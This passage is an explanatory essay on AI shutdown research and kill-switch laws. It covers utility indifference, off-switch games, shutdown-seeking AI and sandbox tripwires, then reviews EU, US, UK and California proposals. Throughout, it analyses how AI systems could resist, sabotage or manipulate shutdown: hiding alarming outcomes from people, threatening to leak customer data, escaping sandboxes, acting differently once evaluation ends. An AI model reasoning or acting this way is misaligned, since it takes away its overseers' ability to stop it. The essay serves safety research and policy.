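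Regular testing makes up for much of this. Pressing the button would reveal corroded contacts or missing wiring. The machine would have no reason to prepare for the test, because it plans as if nobody will press the button. People would have to do all the maintenance and test every program and machine that the original machine had created, but they would mostly be looking for ordinary neglect, which tests detect well.

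Utility indifference can also give the machine a reason to interfere with its button when things go badly. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to the machine and tails is worth 0, so watching the coin yields 5 on average. The machine can instead build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which raises E[N | no press] to 10, so the machine builds the arm even though it doesn't affect the coin. A machine that could not reach its button might instead plan to do something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

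The machine also has a reason to stop people from pressing the button after what it counts as good news. Suppose its goal is faulty, and its current plan has a 10% chance of a result that it values at 100 but people would find alarming, and a 90% chance of a result that it values at 10. If people press the button whenever they see the alarming result, E[N | no press] is 10. If the machine hides that result from them, E[N | no press] rises to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, so the machine does better by hiding it. Blocking a test at a random moment would not change either figure, so the machine would let every random test succeed but still prevent people from pressing the button in response to the alarming result.

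Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about consequences might remove this incentive. They are less hopeful about stopping the machine from neglecting the switch, because the neglect follows from the same balancing that makes the machine indifferent. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids this neglect, but the machine still acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

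### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the machine a reason to accept shutdown. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. When considering an action, it can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

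Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which, and the robot does not.

- **Acting** yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Switching off** yields 0.
- **Deferring** to a person who never errs yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that aims to do what a person wants never loses by deferring to that person, if the person is perfectly rational, because such a person allows the robot's action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, it strictly prefers to defer. It treats a press of the off switch as information about what the person wants, which a shutdown caused by lightning would not provide.

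People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% confident that the action is good, acting yields 9 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10e, so the person's error rate must be below 0.05.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
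|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

If the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it went ahead. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car going to preschool with a toddler as its only passenger, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But people most need to stop a robot that is confidently mistaken, and such a robot has the least reason to let them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if people are imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want.

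A fixed error rate may overstate how often people make mistakes in emergencies. In the original paper, people make fewer mistakes as more is at stake. Under its formula, someone who errs 5% of the time when the stake is 10 would err about 0.3% of the time when it is 20. However, high stakes improve people's decisions only if they recognize the stakes, and the OpenAI staff who looked into the alert on June 27 misjudged a serious problem because they did not know how serious it was.

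Designers could make the robot less confident, but that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so the problem is likely to be worse for a general assistant than for a robot that performs one task.

Testing slightly weakens the robot's reason to defer, because a press in a test is unrelated to whether the action is bad. If tests permanently canceled a random 6% of its actions, the robot that was 95% confident would expect 0.94 × 9.5 = 8.93 from deferring and would do better by acting alone. Monthly tests interrupt far fewer actions, and operators usually let the robot finish afterward, so this effect should rarely matter.

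### When the machine's model of people is wrong

A machine can learn only about the things its designers left uncertain. Soares and colleagues had already illustrated this with a machine built to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and be willing to learn, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

Carey shows that a single programming error can have the same effect. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty machine always rates the risky action higher, so no information from the human can change its choice. If θ is 1, it ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. This happens in 5%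 of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since the best possible outcome is only 2, people should expect to lose by using the machine, whatever orders they give.

Programming the machine to always obey a shutdown order solves this version of the problem. The human can ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. The problem returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the order works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that people have verified. An off switch is for when the other safeguards have failed, so it should work even if part of the machine's model of human values is wrong. A factory emergency stop depends on even less, since it bypasses the robot's software.

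In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that a machine may refuse to defer even without a programming error. An assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. It is therefore 90% confident that she wants the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate, but if the answer is misleading at rate e, asking is worth

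0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

The assistant therefore books without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. In the example with +10 and −10, the limit at 90% confidence would be 10%. It is much lower here because wrongly rejecting a good hotel loses 45 on average, while approving a bad one loses only 5.

The assistant could mishear its owner, and she could lie or not know what she wants. A better microphone would help only with the mishearing. The assistant might also listen to her answer and then ignore it, which would give it information without giving her control.

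Neth also argues that a machine may not always want the information. The proof that free information never hurts assumes that the machine is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. But correct updating can require an impractical amount of computation, so real machines will at best approximate it. A machine that pays special attention to the worst outcomes may also avoid information because the information could mislead it.

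Neth argues that even if the machine deferred almost every time, one refusal could cause irreversible harm, and that misleading signals are common. He also points out that the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

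### When the machine and its operator know different things

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop another assumption, that the human knows everything relevant. They find that even an AI assistant that wants exactly what a perfectly rational human wants can do better by bypassing the off switch.

In their example, the assistant has code for deleting some files. It knows whether the code is for older or newer computers, and the human knows which version the computer runs. Each version and each kind of code is equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

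| Computer | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. This yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The human then knows from being asked that the code is newer. Under the best policy for the pair, the assistant therefore acts without permission half the time.

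Giving people more information can make this worse. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When the human knows the full number, the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking under the best policy.

The assistant could solve the problem by reporting everything it has observed. If it told the human which kind of code it had, the human could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to pass on all its observations can always defer without loss. Partial communication is less reliable and can even reduce deference. A full report is practical when there are only two kinds of code, but not when an AI system reads thousands of documents an hour. Perhaps people should sometimes accept a worse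 result in return for being asked, since a policy that maximizes the average result can still leave them without control.

### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley expected a solution to consist of conditions on a machine's preferences, a proof that these conditions keep it shutdownable, and a way to train machines to satisfy them. His later proposal, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), starts by giving up completeness, one of the conditions in his theorems, so that the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions an agent goes through, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown.

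A fact-finding agent of this kind prefers to find more facts when choosing between two short lives or two long ones, but it has no preference between any short life and any long one. Adding a fact to either life in such a pair still doesn't make the agent prefer it, as it would if the agent were indifferent between them.

Thornley wants this gap to make the agent neutral, meaning that it will not give anything up to make one length of life more likely than another. Suppose a short life and a long life are equally likely, and the agent will discover 3 facts in the short one and 10 in the long one. If it could raise the chance of the long life to 90% by giving up one fact, a neutral agent would decline.

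| | Leave the switch alone | Interfere |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facts in a short life | 3 | 2 |
| Facts in a long life | 10 | 9 |
| Average over both lengths | 6.5 | 8.3 |

An agent that maximizes the average will interfere with the switch. A neutral agent will leave it alone, because it compares lives of the same length, and interfering is worse at both lengths. This comparison works only if each option leaves some chance of each length, which should nearly always be true because a realistic agent can't be certain when someone will switch it off.

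Such an agent is trained by putting it through the same situation many times and shrinking the reward each time it repeats a length it has already chosen. In a simplified example with ten runs and two lengths, the reward for each length starts at 1 and falls by 10% with each repetition. An agent that always chooses the longer length earns a total of about 6.5, while one that chooses each length five times earns about 8.2. Because the agent does not remember its earlier runs, its best approach is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

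Researchers score the resulting agents on usefulness (how well they pursue the goal at each length) and neutrality (how evenly they choose among lengths). In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents to move around small simulated grids, and the agents learned to be both useful and neutral. This suggests that neutrality need not make an agent much worse at its task. But moving around a grid is much simpler than running a company's computers, where an agent has many more ways to affect its own shutdown.

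Neutrality also does not make an agent prefer to comply. If it could delay shutdowns without giving anything up, it might choose at random and delay about half of them, so the design relies on interference always requiring the agent to give something up. The agent would not give anything up to maintain its switch either. Cleaning corroded contacts would take time whether its life was short or long, and would otherwise only change how likely each was. People would therefore have to test and repair the switch regularly, as they would with the form of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues analyze. Designers would also have to decide which events count as shutdown. If a flat battery counted, the agent might have no reason to recharge.

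### Machines that want to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving a machine the goal of being shut down. A dangerous machine that gained access to its own off switch would then press it. They call this a tripwire, because the machine would reveal its dangerous abilities by shutting itself down before it used them to harm people.

A machine like this is useful only if it cannot easily reach the switch. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests giving it a secondary goal to pursue if it fails to shut itself down. Alternatively, the developers could promise to shut it down after it has done a reasonable job. A machine of modest ability would then do the work.

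Conitzer's design puts one sandbox, or restricted computing environment, inside another. The AI system starts in the inner sandbox, which is deliberately somewhat weak. The outer sandbox is as hard to escape as the developers can make it, and it contains a simple, reliable off switch outside the inner one. Any ability that would worry the developers should also give the system a quick way to reach the switch. For instance, they could tell it about a public web page that shuts it down when it visits, so that it could switch itself off as soon as it gained unrestricted internet access. To detect an ability to manipulate people, they could set puzzles about human psychology that are easier than actual manipulation and that open the inner sandbox when solved.

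The attraction is that nobody has to notice the danger or be willing to press the switch, so the design relies less on the premises about people. It also does not need the machine to be neutral about its shutdown. Conitzer offers an informal proof that developers would never create a dangerous system if four things were true:

- Every dangerous set of abilities is preceded by a weaker one that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
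- Developers test a system with abilities between these two levels before they build a more powerful one.
- The system escapes immediately and presses the switch.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer regards these assumptions as strong and does not claim that developers can meet them. Developers might keep strengthening the inner sandbox after each shutdown until the off switch was harder to reach than the outside world. A system could also pursue its goal in drastic ways, such as destroying much more than itself or creating other AI systems to make sure that it stayed off. He would therefore ask it to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, though that too is hard to specify. A society might also come to depend on a system that only later reaches the switch.

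The most direct danger, which Soares and colleagues warn about, is that a machine with a strong incentive to be shut down, but no access to its off button, might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. Suppose the developers promise to switch off a machine after a ten-hour job. If it threatened to publish customer data instead, they might switch it off within a minute. A machine that prefers an earlier shutdown would then have a reason to make the threat rather than do the job.

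Goldstein and Robinson consider this objection and argue that the problem is not so serious. Their view seems more plausible for a machine that can easily reach its own switch than for one that cannot. Writing an alarming message takes very little ability, so a machine could do it long before it could escape even a weak sandbox. The developers could refuse to shut the machine down when it sends such a message, but they have an off switch so that they can stop a machine that threatens people.

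Routine tests would reward a machine that wants to be off. If it were still learning, a test soon after bad behavior could encourage that behavior, so testers should choose the timing without regard to what the machine has just done. Such a machine has no reason to sabotage its off switch, but it may have a reason to damage whatever lets people turn it back on after a test, such as its power supply or the file containing its weights.

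### Ranking shutdown above every other goal

Another possibility is to separate the goal of accepting shutdown from the machine's task and give that goal absolute priority. With a fixed penalty for tampering, the coffee robot would still tamper if a delivery were valuable enough. Under a strict ranking, it would first rule out every action that interferes with its switch, then choose the best way to deliver the coffee from the actions that remain, so no delivery could be valuable enough to make it tamper. If a duty to maintain the switch also ranked above the task, the robot would have a reason to clean corroded contacts.

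The instructions that worked best in the shutdown experiments similarly ranked shutdown above everything else. But a prompt is a much weaker measure than a built-in ranking, because the model can misinterpret or fail to follow it.

An absolute priority can also be excessive. Soares and colleagues point out that a machine told to preserve its shutdown behavior above all else might spend large amounts of resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. If every action carries some tiny risk of affecting the switch, the machine may never get to its task. Designers would have to allow some small level of risk, below which the machine would weigh everything in the usual way.

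Operators would also find it hard to confirm that the ranking had survived an attack or a change to the program. No procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will always accept shutdown. Checking a particular program over a limited number of steps is easier, so operators might be able to verify a simple controller for its next hour of work. They would have to repeat this check regularly, much as they would a test of the switch.

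### Putting these motives into a real system

All these designs assume that developers can choose a machine's goals. Developers can influence the goals of current language models only indirectly, through training and instructions. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules such as maximizing expected value, but notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such a rule.

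Conitzer gives an example of how this could go wrong. Suppose developers have trained a model to complete every objective, and then tell it that its main objective is to shut down and its secondary objective is to help users. Because of the earlier training, the model might postpone the shutdown until it had helped users as much as possible, perhaps by making major changes in the world. Training can also produce a system that seems to have the right goal throughout evaluation but pursues a different one afterward.

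Developers therefore need to check how a system responds to shutdown during many kinds of work, including work outside its training. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes turning any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, which could make the checks more varied than another series of math problems. A model might still recognize them as tests.

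## Laws and bills that require a switch and proof that it works

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to build an off switch for an AI system and how often to test it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written or proposed several rules that would make at least the first decision for them. Nearly all of these rules concern the ability to stop a system, but few require proof that the switch works. The table shows their status in late November 2026.

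| Text | What someone must be able to stop | Who may order a stop | Required test of the switch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | The person overseeing the system | None on a schedule | Law, but does not apply yet |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act, first draft | AI control of critical infrastructure | The operator | Test of a plan for running without AI | Legislature removed these duties |
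| Montana's Right to Compute Act, final text | Nothing | Nobody | None | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The most expensive commercial AI systems | Secretary of Homeland Security | None before an emergency | Bill |
| Amendment to a UK cybersecurity bill | AI systems and the data centers that run them | The government | None reported | Proposal |
| California's SB 1047 | The most expensive models, in copies the developer controls | The developer | Yearly outside audit of compliance | Vetoed in 2024 |
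| California's 2026 recommendations | AI companies' models | The state, in an emergency | Outside verification, with no interval | Advice only |

### Europe's "stop" button

The European Parliament recommended kill switches for robots in 2017, and the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes something similar compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure, so a general assistant is not high-risk merely because it is very capable.

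Article 14 addresses more of the off-switch claim than just the button. The safe state matters for systems that are dangerous to stop abruptly, such as one controlling a chemical plant. Overseers must also be able to notice anomalies and must know that people tend to trust a machine's output too much, which helps with premise 2. Another article requires companies that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

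The Act sets no schedule for testing the button. Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it, and many are allowed to assess their own compliance. They must also monitor the system after the sale, which would probably reveal a button that failed when someone pressed it, but not a broken button that nobody had tried.

Article 14 has no practical effect yet. Most high-risk systems were due to comply in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as elevators.

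Under the AI Act, authorities can also order a provider to withdraw a high-risk system in some circumstances. An article on the legal news site Mondaq calls this a kill switch power but questions how well it would work if the system ran outside the EU and caused harm inside it. To carry out such an order, the provider still needs a switch that works.

### What Montana removed from its bill

Montana came close to requiring both an off switch and a test of what happens after someone uses it. The *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it in the Montana Legislature, applied wherever an AI system controlled all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The operator had to be able to cut off the system's control and return the facility to people "within a reasonable amount of time". The operator also had to test a plan for running the facility without AI and review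 that plan every year.

Such a test would have kept a fallback ready, so operators would have had less to lose by using the switch. But in the draft, the word "annually" applied to the review and not clearly to the test, and the draft did not require operators to try cutting off the AI system while it was in control.

The Montana Legislature then removed the requirements for an ability to disable the system, a return to human control, and an annual review and test. The amended bill instead requires a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized standard, and the operator may write it after starting to use the system. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The amendment also narrowed the rule to "critical" AI, which excludes systems for narrow procedural tasks and several other kinds.

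The final version of the act, which the Montana Legislature passed in 2025, kept these changes. It also revised the list of purposes that can justify restrictions on computing, replacing making sure that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure with making sure that the facility "develops a risk management policy". The section now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), does not mention shutdown.

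Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill as one "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", although the bill, which the governor signed on April 16, 2025, no longer contains that requirement. Anyone who relied on that description would wrongly think that Montana had an off-switch law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the US government used export controls when it wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026. A month later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a power specifically for this purpose in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company sells access to the technology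 and earns at least $500 million a year from it. It would therefore not cover a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers, though the Department of Homeland Security could change the definitions by rule.

Each company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

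The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an older version. Feldgoise and colleagues describe a similar choice between narrow and broad interventions.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to act following a "covered incident". The company would operate the switch itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would not create a government-operated switch or give officials access to a developer's servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so an order would stop a system without deleting it.

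The sponsors describe this power more broadly than the bill does. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill allows an order only after the Secretary finds that an incident has happened. Some of the incidents it covers involve no damage, so an order could still come before anyone was hurt.

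Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. A year of fines at the lower rate would total $730 million, which is more than the qualifying revenue of the smallest company the bill covers but about 1.5% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion.

The bill does not require a company to test its switch. Officials would use audits, the system's records or on-site inspections to check that a company had carried out an emergency order, but these checks would come too late to find a faulty switch before it was needed. The department would have to write rules within 90 days and renew them every year, and it could perhaps use them to require tests. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

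A clause on repairs makes the lack of a testing duty more serious. If a technical defect puts a company in violation, the company has 30 days after discovering the defect to correct it without penalty. A company that never tests its switch may never discover a defect, and so may never have to repair one. With monthly tests, the 30-day allowance would do little harm. For the switch that develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year, taking the full 30 days over every repair would raise the average probability of failure from 0.08% to about 0.25%.

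### The bills after the November elections

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu argued that Congress should pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that people close to the talks saw little chance of that. They thought only a different AI safety bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were preparing with Majority Leader John Thune, could succeed before 2027.

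A second proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, has versions in both chambers. According to ITPro, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track its version on September 16, and Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced a House version eight days later. Kean said people must stay in control of complex AI systems. ITPro's account does not mention any requirement to test the button.

Both proposals were still on the list that Feldgoise and colleagues published on November 12, after the elections. If this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

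The next Congress may be more receptive. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which would require the support of 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin sees some unclear signs that kill switches might win that much support. He considers kill switches one of the milder measures and thinks much stronger ones are necessary.

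Members of Congress are also working on broader bills. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes an outline of a SAFE AI Act that three representatives released on November 19. The act would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", a phrase the outline does not define further.

### A British power over data centers

After the Fable shutdown cut off British customers, a member of the UK Parliament proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Mondaq says the amendment would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data center running one. The government could do so only if it had good reason to think that the technology "has been compromised" and would probably endanger people's lives or disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. Existing export controls can stop British technology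 from going abroad but would not directly stop a British company from using it at home.

Authority over data centers would help if a model's developer could not stop it or refused to. The American bill lets officials give orders only to the company that sells the AI system, so they might have no one to instruct if a copy were running on a third party's servers.

The word "compromised" is less suitable. It fits a system that attackers have taken over, but a court might doubt that it fits one that causes harm while pursuing its own task, with nobody else involved. An amendment from one member is also far from becoming law.

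### California's plan for independently verified shutdown

California began considering an off-switch requirement before Congress did. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", in the words of CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The shutdown would have had to cover training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to set out in advance the conditions for a shutdown and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.

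*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticized the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Discussion of the off switch then stopped for a time, and an expert report that Jackson describes, published in June 2025, did not mention one.

California passed SB 53, a transparency law, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on public bodies to check the claims.

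Newsom returned to the off switch on September 18, 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. He issued an executive order that asked officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by November 16. One idea they were to study was a shutdown mechanism whose effectiveness independent parties would verify on an ongoing basis. The order did not require companies to install a switch, but it contains the fullest official version of the proposal to test one, because testing would be continuous and the developer would not do it.

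The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. The state would set minimum standards itself, a clear departure from SB 53.

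"Verified" could mean only that an auditor had read the company's shutdown procedure, which would show that the company had a plan. Watching a demonstration would be much better, because it would expose a switch that didn't work. But a demonstration on an agreed date would be as predictable as the laboratory test that Volkswagen's cars passed. The governor's announcement doesn't specify how often the checks would happen or whether verifiers could stop a model without warning.

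The report is advisory. Turning it into law is up to the legislature and the next governor, who, according to Bureau of AI, has said he will start working on it with legislators in January. Two laws that Newsom signed shortly before his order already provide part of the necessary structure. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

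### Whether any text addresses sabotage by the AI system

A law can require an off switch without addressing the risk that the AI will interfere with it. When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* pointed out that models can hide their motives, copy themselves or disable the switch.

The bill covers some of this. Its list of covered incidents includes sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down, and cases where a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The list also includes loss of control, which covers a system that subverts such a mechanism or gains unauthorized access to its own weights. Disabling, resisting and sabotage would all count. A company would have to report such an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and the Secretary could order a shutdown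 even if nobody had been harmed.

All of these incidents count only if they happen outside "structured testing". The exception is reasonable because researchers who study interference provoke it on purpose, and they might stop if every result brought a federal investigation. But the exception also weakens the case for testing the switch. If a model tampered with its shutdown command during ordinary work and a test later revealed the damage, the tampering should count because it happened outside the test. If the model instead resisted shutdown during the test itself, its company could argue that nothing reportable had happened. A better rule would require companies to report interference in tests but allow emergency orders only for interference outside them.

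This exception could have mattered in the July attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. If the bill had been law and the activity had counted as an incident, the company's report would have been due by July 12, in the middle of the attack. The staff could reasonably have thought that a hacking test was exempt. The bill defines one kind of exempt testing as taking place in a controlled environment, and an environment is no longer controlled once agents have reached the internet. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define.

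A law that only responds to incidents cannot address conditional sabotage. If a switch works in every test, the company has nothing to report, and the first sign of trouble would be a failed emergency order. The Secretary could then order the same company to try something else, or fine it, but neither would stop the machine.

The EU's AI Act does not consider that an AI system might sabotage its own off switch. Its article on cybersecurity protects high-risk systems against outsiders who try to alter them. California's recommendations leave the most room for a remedy, since verifiers could inspect the switch and press it at unpredictable times. Somebody would still have to write those methods into the rules, and the announcement does not mention sabotage by a model.

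### A false sense of safety

Critics of mandatory switches worry that the public, and perhaps the companies, would put too much faith in them. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety". He fears companies would do only what the government required, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Newsom made a related complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that it "could give the public a false sense of security".

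Thierer's warning fits the AI Kill Switch Act well. A company could comply by having a shutdown command that it had never used. An official certificate of compliance would be worse than none in that case, because it would discourage people from asking whether the command worked. The obvious remedy is to require tests and publish the results. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, told ITPro that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself, but that organizations could rely on controls they can verify instead of on vendors' claims.

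Companies are also probably not competing hard on this point. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organization had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. Kiteworks sells security products, and few of these organizations would fall under the bills because most use AI systems rather than develop them. Still, when so many organizations have no tested switch, even a low minimum requirement would be an improvement.

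Thierer also argues that American rules would burden American companies while Chinese developers carried on as before. Another expert, quoted by Computer Weekly, says criminals can run open or foreign models that no US order can reach. Both are right about the limits of the law. Lieu answered that the advanced models doing the unauthorized hacking were closed ones, which their developers can switch off. Keeping a shutdown command working also costs a large developer very little compared with training a model, so the competitive harm would come mainly from unnecessary shutdowns.

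### Unclear triggers and political misuse

Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026), in their Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The objection applies to California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act, which rely on words such as "emergency" and "danger" that officials would have to define in the middle of a crisis.

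The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer. It names the official who decides and the officials to consult, and two of its triggers have numerical thresholds: unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Its definition of loss of control is much looser. Read literally, it covers any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, including a customer service chatbot that starts arguing about football. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out shutting down the chatbot, but this requirement leaves a great deal to the Secretary's judgment.

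That discretion raises fears of political misuse. For example, a government that disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could claim that the system was pursuing an unintended goal. Thierer calls a government-mandated switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if someone abuses it, and thinks it conflicts with the constitutional protection of free speech. According to Reason, Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for emergencies in 2010 and abandoned it, partly because of such fears.

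The bill has some protections against this. The Secretary would have to explain every order to Congress, and the company could ask the Secretary to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court. But an objection does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and an objection that gets no answer is considered refused. A company that kept its model running for those five days could face fines of up to $100 million. An abusive order in the last week before an election could therefore cause harm before any judge considered it.

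Misuse is possible without such a law too, since the government has already shut down two models under export rules written for another purpose. Mondaq reports that American technology companies want a law on kill switches with objective and transparent criteria, because export controls are open to political pressure. A narrower definition of loss of control and a court hearing within a day or two would address much of Thierer's concern. The power could still be abused, and how much that matters depends on how likely one thinks a real emergency is.

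People outside the government could also misuse a switch. The expert in Computer Weekly warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. Large providers can already turn off their own models, so a law would add fewer new targets than this warning suggests. But it would introduce emergency orders, and staff would need a quick way to confirm that an order was genuine.

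### Auditors who depend on the developer

Outside verification is worth little if the verifier sees only what the developer chooses to show. Bureau of AI makes this point about the California report, saying such a review would be external but not independent. An off switch is harder to check independently than a document, because a realistic test means stopping the developer's own computers, and only the developer's engineers may know how every part of the system connects. Ziosi and colleagues note that the companies also hold much of the expertise. An auditor hired by the developer, as under SB 1047, would have a further reason not to insist on an expensive surprise test.

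California's register of auditors could help by setting standards for independence, and Bureau of AI reports that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would guarantee verifiers a place inside the companies. That access matters because an auditor in the building can choose when to run a test and watch the network equipment directly instead of relying on a presentation. But auditors who spend years inside one company may grow too close to its staff. Rotating them and having the state pay them from a fee on all developers would reduce that risk, though the companies would probably still have to teach them how the switch works.
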